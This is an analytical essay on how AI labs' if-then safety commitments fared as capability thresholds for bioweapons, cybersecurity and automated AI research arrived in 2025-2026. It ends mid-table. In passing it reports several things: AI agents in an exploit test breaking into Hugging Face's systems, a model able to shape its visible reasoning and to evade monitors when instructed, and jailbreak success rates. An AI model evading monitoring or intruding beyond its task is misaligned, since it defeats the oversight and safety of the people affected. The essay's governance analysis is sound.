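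That was a sensible time to act. OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists on a written test a month earlier, and the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory had not yet produced results. Waiting for proof would have left the model unprotected in the meantime.

Anthropic had described its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. They had four layers:

- access controls, with exemptions for vetted users who have a legitimate need
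- classifiers, which are separate AI models that check prompts and answers as they appear and can block them
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers

ASL-3 also covers security, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any filters. Anthropic's plans included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and planting fake weights as bait.

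Eight days before the launch, version 2.2 narrowed the range of threats the security standard covered. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger at the lower weapons threshold came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Anthropic also reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

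This is a fair argument about an insider who steals a model for one group. It is weaker for an insider who posts the weights online, since that would give everyone a model without safeguards. The argument also doesn't depend on evidence that was new in May 2025, so Anthropic could have written the standard that way from the start. Instead, it loosened the standard just before it had to meet it.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a bigger failure. Over eleven months, it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted for most of the time that ASL-3 had been in force, which was less than fifteen months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the disclosure, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier,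 so nobody had considered and approved it as an exemption. Some contractors might have qualified for one, because the policy allowed lighter filtering for sufficiently trusted users if Anthropic controlled and monitored their access. Anthropic lowered the favourable verdict it had given itself in February, but still rated the risk as low.

Anthropic kept the central part of this promise. It named a warning sign, accepted that it could not rule the sign out, and had costly safeguards running on the day of the launch. But the protection was less complete than it looked at the time. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and nothing suggests that any of them misused the access, but the safeguard was off for eleven months without anyone noticing, so the company was not checking it properly.

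Anthropic has changed its promised response to the higher weapons threshold. Version 2.1 added this threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and listed it among those that would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. Since February 2026, Anthropic has planned only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers. In May 2026 it also rewrote the threshold. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace the help of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole process of developing and using a weapon. This demands more of the model than "significantly help", but the threshold now covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, whereas the February wording covered only much deadlier ones.

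### One threshold in place of two

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often.

| Version | Warning sign | What Anthropic said would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that significantly advances AI development | Stronger safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Either full automation of entry-level AI research, or a dramatic acceleration of progress | A set of required safeguards for each |
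| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A list of company plans, with delay only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | The same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Either AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that AI plausibly caused and that looks likely to accelerate further | The same |

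By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the entry-level threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals, and how the company had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". As with ASL-3, Anthropic began to respond before it had decided whether the warning sign had arrived. It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, as it had promised a few months earlier for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

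Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no separate threshold for entry-level research. It splits the old promise into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are much stricter and include security strong enough to resist well-resourced states, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

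An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it must match their precautions before proceeding. The policy does not require a delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close in capability and some are less careful.

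### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main defence was that AI companies faced a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would be unable to do research on the best models. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, expected people to be upset that Anthropic was giving up what looked like binding commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get a different impression.

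Anthropic and its defenders also argued that the old policy was unworkable at the higher thresholds. One problem is a grey zone in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company's admission that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Under the rule from version 2.0, a model in the grey zone needed the same safeguards as a clearly dangerous one. This was expensive but possible for ASL-3. At the threshold for automated research, the company might need to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers in the world, and nobody knows how to do that quickly. Anthropic looked into one option, keeping its models on isolated networks, and reported being "skeptical" that it was feasible within the next one or two years. The old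 policy could therefore have forced an indefinite pause over a danger that might not exist.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that a threshold which triggers a very burdensome response gives the company a reason not to declare that it has crossed it. Readers could then be misled about the risk. The February announcement about Opus 4.6 shows how this could happen, since Anthropic had to make a subjective judgement about whether it had crossed a threshold, and crossing it would create work for the company. This incentive doesn't mean that the judgement was wrong.

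The critics' case rests on what people had been told. One critic recalled asking Anthropic employees about earlier, vaguer promises not to advance the state of AI. In almost every conversation, the critic said, employees answered that the scaling policy was different because it was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Critics also noted that Karnofsky had written a report recommending if-then commitments. Another critic said that anyone who had believed in the policy should feel betrayed, and asked people to notice how often such cynicism proved right. A reader then asked where he had called the policy empty in advance, which was a reasonable question because cynics should also put their predictions on record beforehand.

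Version 3.0 contains the strongest evidence for the critics. In it, Anthropic conceded that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with less careful rivals, and said the change was preparation for probably having to make that choice. The escape clause had been written for roughly that situation, but Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy instead. Invoking the clause would have required it to say that a competitor had passed a threshold without safeguards. Anthropic removed the commitment before the condition for suspending it had been met.

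Anthropic withdrew its promised response, but this was not moving the goalposts in the strict sense, because it had not declared the research threshold crossed and had already raised the problem of careless competitors in the escape clause. It explained the change openly, but most of its reasons were available in 2023, and it acted just as crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. People who had treated the implied pause as a firm promise were right to feel let down, even though the text had always allowed the change.

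### What Anthropic offered in exchange

The new version added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and safety research. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and publicly grades its progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, sets out the dangers of the company's models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors pose the same dangers, it must compare its models and precautions with theirs in the report, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

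METR (2026) examined the first report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that Opus 4.6 could not do the research.

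In the reports, Anthropic has disclosed facts it did not have to, including the gap in the bioweapon filters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, had been sceptical of the reports, but after the second one he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong. He said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not such full disclosure of them.

Outside review has been less independent than the policy aims for. Version 3.4 lets reviewers in a compulsory review publish freely, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they protect confidential information, but no review has yet been compulsory. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to redact any of their text or veto the whole review, but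 did neither.

### How close was the threshold in July?

The second Risk Report, in August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes the latest change to the research threshold, which had taken effect on 8 July. The new wording defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each normally improve threefold a year. Together they make models 3 × 3 = 9 times more powerful, in effect, each year. A doubled rate would multiply this effective power by

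9 × 9 = 81

in a single year. The new wording compares progress with two baselines, the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Progress must be twice as fast as both.

The change settled a question that had come up inside the company. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research far more productive but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace constant, because the slowdown might keep offsetting the speed-up. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to detect a runaway process. But it also excludes a case that a reader of the February version might have expected to count, in which AI does most of the research while progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic made the change a week before the end of the period the report covered, when the measurements were very near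 the limit.

The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the company's documents, reports that METR read the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, models would become about 76 times more powerful in a year at a factor of 1.97 and 81 times at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

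METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore judged it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed what METR calls the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Such a threshold is set low enough for the response to begin before the real danger arrives, and Anthropic intends this one to capture the onset of AI that improves itself, not the final stage. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who had looked at the question leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

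Whether the threshold has been reached is less certain because the causes of the speedup are disputed. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but it also believed that AI had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. If the 2025 pace counts as progress made without much help from AI, it becomes part of the baseline that must be doubled, which makes the threshold much harder to reach. Otherwise, the threshold may have been reached in the summer.

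METR's twofold estimate for October is no more decisive, because its range of 1.3 to 3 would mean, in Anthropic's example, models becoming anywhere from 17 to 729 times more powerful in a year. Published estimates rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists at least 1.5 in one model's documentation, about 1.7 in another's, and about 1.9 once METR included models that Anthropic was using only internally.

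Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, went further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public evidence that the threshold looked already crossed, and calculated what a doubling implies about researchers. Anthropic's example shows why the effect on them must be larger. If computing power still improves threefold in a year, better methods have to supply the other 81 / 3 = 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years' worth of ordinary improvement. But better methods depend on experiments as well as people. If the rate of improvement is proportional to

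√(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

and the computing power is no greater than it would have been, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra's own range was four to nine, which she raised to about ten because the easiest ideas run out faster when research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally reported a boost of about twelve.

These figures depend heavily on the formula, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Still, they suggest that the tenfold boost one interviewed researcher named as a milestone may be closer than METR's twofold estimate implies.

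Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, a legitimate concern because the redacted material might describe how to bring about the danger. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word, and METR itself found much of the evidence open to several interpretations.

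### The declaration in the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its clearest statements about the threshold appeared in its investor documents. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. By then it was also telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next version, on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold.

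Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document dated 9 November that describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic gave its view that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

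The two statements are compatible. The system card concerns one model, while the acceleration part of the threshold concerns the pace of progress across models and is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Including expectations is sensible for a warning sign, because by the time a new model shows that progress has accelerated, the research that produced it is over.

But a declaration based on forecasts is harder to check. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating forecasts for future models, among other things. The prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how large an acceleration it expects, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page in the following days, so a reader who followed only the safety policy could easily have missed that the policy's most serious threshold had been met.

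The declaration partly supports the argument about incentives. When crossing a research threshold carried a binding response, Anthropic found that its model fell short. Nine months later, when much less depended on the answer, it declared the new threshold met. But Anthropic also had other reasons to do so, since its models had improved a great deal and misleading investors in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, a stronger penalty than anything in a voluntary policy. The July revision also did not help Anthropic avoid the declaration, since Anthropic met the revised threshold.

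### What was due, and what followed

Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic will do at this threshold:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including from insiders and from AI systems themselves
- assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
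- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

The records are probably the most important of these now. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that, as AI does more of the company's work, parts of that work may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control.

None of the five is a reason to stop, and the company had begun on some of them well before the declaration, including the security projects, which it had launched by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties for biological weapons. Warning signs are meant to prompt early work, but because the company had started early, the declaration itself triggered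 very little.

The stricter duties depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. A Risk Report that covers such a model and omits important evidence must undergo full outside review. Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it, so it is not clear that this rule applies yet. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show whether Anthropic thinks it does. The duty to delay has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic has or will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, which the declaration may satisfy. The second is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which would be hard to meet while OpenAI's newest model trades first place with Anthropic's on tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

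Under version 2.2, by contrast, a dramatic acceleration was a warning sign with required safeguards attached, and Anthropic could not have continued without them.

Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December, and the page still lists version 3.4, from July, as current. So three weeks after the declaration, Anthropic had not changed the threshold or the response that goes with it.

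Anthropic did take a step that the policy had not required. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in any circumstances, and this has been explicit since April. The pause looks more like the response the 2023 policy implied than anything in the list above.

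However, a pause on general release protects the public from misuse of a new model, while automated research can continue inside the company, where a model can speed up work on its successor without ever being released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its best released model. The old promise covered training as well as deployment, and Anthropic has not said that it will stop training new models.

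### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay published the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" and proposes a law with five elements: required risk assessments; testing and auditing; outside evaluators with access like an employee's; speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement; and a slower pace across the frontier. An earlier essay, published in the autumn, had called for evaluators inside companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

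Of the proposals, the speed limit most directly addresses the research threshold, and it follows from the argument for version 3.0. If no company can safely slow down alone, the response has to be a rule that binds them all. Anthropic had been moving towards this for some months. Fortune (2026) reported in June that two Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, were urging an industry-wide pause, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic promised, in its Roadmap, a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027.

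This makes the 2026 revision easier to defend than it was in February. Anthropic has campaigned for a common rule and has given up some sales by pausing releases. If it had done nothing to get other companies to pause, then saying it dropped its own commitment because they would not follow would have been an excuse. But the common rule does not exist yet, and by Anthropic's own account the threshold has already been reached.

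Amodei still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a new conditional claim, and the promised response is stronger than any left in the policy. But the warning sign is a change of belief inside the company. There is no event outsiders could observe, no deadline, and nobody outside Anthropic to judge whether the change has happened.

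## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have if-then commitments, and both have seen warning signs arrive. Anthropic withdrew a promised response when it came close to the threshold. OpenAI reached its most serious threshold before deciding how to respond. Google DeepMind declared alerts in 2025 that required it to do little more than make a plan.

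### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and to stop developing one that still scored critical.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that it dropped the low and medium levels and kept only High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, while a Critical one could create new ways. In biology, for example, High means meaningfully helping a novice make a known threat. Critical includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

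OpenAI also stopped scoring models after safeguards. This made sense, because a filter on a model's answers doesn't change what the model could do without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now allows the company to release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI decides when safeguards meet that standard, and a model no longer has to get below a fixed score.

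The revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put this change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In 2023 OpenAI had defined the Critical level of persuasion as content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It now argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to provide part of the defence against persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI had not released any model that it rated High for persuasion, so it did not drop the category after a warning sign had arrived, though it could have made the same argument about severe harm in 2023.

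OpenAI also added an escape clause like Anthropic's. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

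The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems to be current. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit new laws, it called the framework the foundation of its approach.

### Biology

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as its first High model in biology. This was a precaution, much like Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a weapon. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and used other models to check conversations about biology. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

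More recent tests show how much a rating depends on judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse some of the questions, which can lower its score below its actual ability, so the company also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
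|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes the third test only if its refusals count as correct. OpenAI's decision to count them is cautious, because a model may refuse questions it could not have answered. The company concluded from the four results that it should treat Astra as High, but acknowledged that studies of people in real laboratories might change this. OpenAI has used the written tests to justify a precaution. Given the results of the Active Site trial, the tests are better suited to that than to proving that Astra has crossed the threshold.

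### The dispute over the first High rating in cybersecurity

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and a dispute followed over which safeguards this rating required.

A High rating in cybersecurity called for protection against theft and misuse. If OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, the framework also seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

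The sentence was already ambiguous before February. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary written soon after the April 2025 revision, lists the misalignment safeguards for High cybersecurity models but adds "probably". OpenAI had ten months to clarify the sentence before it mattered, and then chose the less demanding reading when a model was ready for release.

In the summer, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No malicious user was involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. This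 doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, but it suggests that the stricter reading was the better policy.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The next cybersecurity threshold, Critical, is much more serious. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

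OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

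Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI declared the threshold met, although it could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short. GovAI had worried that a burdensome response would discourage such declarations. That pressure was weaker here because OpenAI had not yet specified what response a Critical model would require.

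OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. The company took extensive measures but did not halt development completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also suspended work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and held back its largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

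Whether this kept the promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the declaration on 1 September, OpenAI could say it had already specified the safeguards, because it described them in the same announcement. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule the threshold out, all development of Astra should have stopped until those safeguards existed. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before the declaration, and released Astra on 3 September.

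The threshold also doesn't fully explain the pause. OpenAI dated the two-week pause from the Hugging Face incident, an actual break-in that it had not named in advance as a warning sign. The break-in may have slowed the company down as much as the threshold did.

The new safeguards were burdensome. OpenAI now runs detectors on a model's internal activity at every step of its output, and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems to investigate. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models covered. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

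Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's own refusals. The calculation shows why it needs them.

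One of those defences, reading the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models instructions about what to include in their reasoning. Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%, so Astra has more control over what a monitor sees. Astra can also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, but OpenAI did and found that it sometimes could when instructed to. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

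OpenAI's delays and computing costs are good evidence that it took the warning sign seriously. But it had known since April 2025 that it needed a response for Critical models, and it wrote one only when it had such a model and wanted to release it. In August it promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release, but it does not appear to have published the revision yet.

### AI that improves AI

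OpenAI's third category, AI self-improvement, corresponds to Anthropic's research threshold. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of about 20) and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double, so AI that sped up research three- or fourfold could meet it without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

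According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in this category. In September, GPT-6 Astra did not reach High either, although it found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was also the first model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising.

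The warning sign arrived on 17 November, a week after Anthropic declared that its own research threshold had been met. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. The card called Astra the first such model OpenAI was "deploying externally", so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

At this level, the framework mainly requires stronger security to stop outsiders from stealing the model. OpenAI also reported more monitoring and more checks on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for declaring the threshold met "rather than dodging", but did not expect these measures to be enough in the situations where they mattered most. One reason for doubt is that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its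 reasoning.

Outsiders depend heavily on the company to know when a threshold like this has been met, because much of the evidence is about its own research, so a dispute about contact with METR matters. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

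Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can want an outside evaluation and still object to how an employee shares information for it. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly without knowing what they shared. The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If the dismissals made other employees more cautious with evaluators, outsiders would find it harder to check the company's ratings, even if OpenAI had good grounds for its decision.

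### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Each level has an early warning threshold, or alert, which has to be far enough below it that a model will not go from one to the other between tests. In the first version, Google DeepMind therefore aimed to repeat its tests each time the effective computing power behind its models grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

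When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the Critical Capability Level, but Google DeepMind thought a new version might within months, so it began carrying out its plan and sped up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

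Starting early is sensible, and OpenAI failed to do this for its Critical level. But a promise to make a plan is easy to keep. An outsider cannot tell from the alert alone what the plan contains, or how close the model is to the level that requires real safeguards. Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing any safety results for it.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk similar to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. The revised framework also has thresholds for AI research. One is for AI that speeds up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another is for AI that can fully automate the work of a team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost.

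The first of these makes the company's statements about its own speed important. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up from AI. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that AI wrote more than 75% of Google's production code, though people were still involved in most changes.

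If writing code takes a quarter of the time needed for an advance, writing it instantly would make the whole process only a third faster. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring progress directly.

A month later, however, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This may be a change of view or a looser use of the term. Both statements could also be true if AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere, a case that Anthropic excluded from its own threshold in July. Under Google DeepMind's wording, too, the lab could come to depend on AI for its progress without reaching the acceleration threshold, though it might still reach the automation threshold.

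The table sets the two companies' declarations beside what each had promised.

| Company | Warning sign | Declared | Response due | Response made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High in biology | July 2025 | Security and protection against misuse | Both, at launch |
| OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | The same, and arguably safeguards against misalignment | Protection against misuse; OpenAI denied that it owed the rest |
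| OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026 | A halt until it had specified safeguards | Partial pauses, new safeguards and limited access |
| OpenAI | High in self-improvement | November 2026 | Stronger security | More security, monitoring and behaviour checks |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattack alert | 2025 | A response plan | A plan and faster work on safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons alert | August 2025 | A response plan | Further testing and planned safeguards |

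## Why warning signs often pass without the promised response

OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded when their warning signs arrived, although OpenAI did less than its framework seemed to require. Many people who had named signs earlier either did nothing or may have changed their minds in ways nobody can check. The table compares the cases on the same four questions.

| Case | Did the event occur? | Did the response follow? | Reason given if not | Available beforehand? |
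|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter on chess | Yes, by 2006 | No | Chess does not need thought | Partly |
| Johnson on Go | Yes, 2016 | No | Human engineers did the work | Yes |
| Kurzweil on the Turing test | Not under his rules | Not due yet | – | – |
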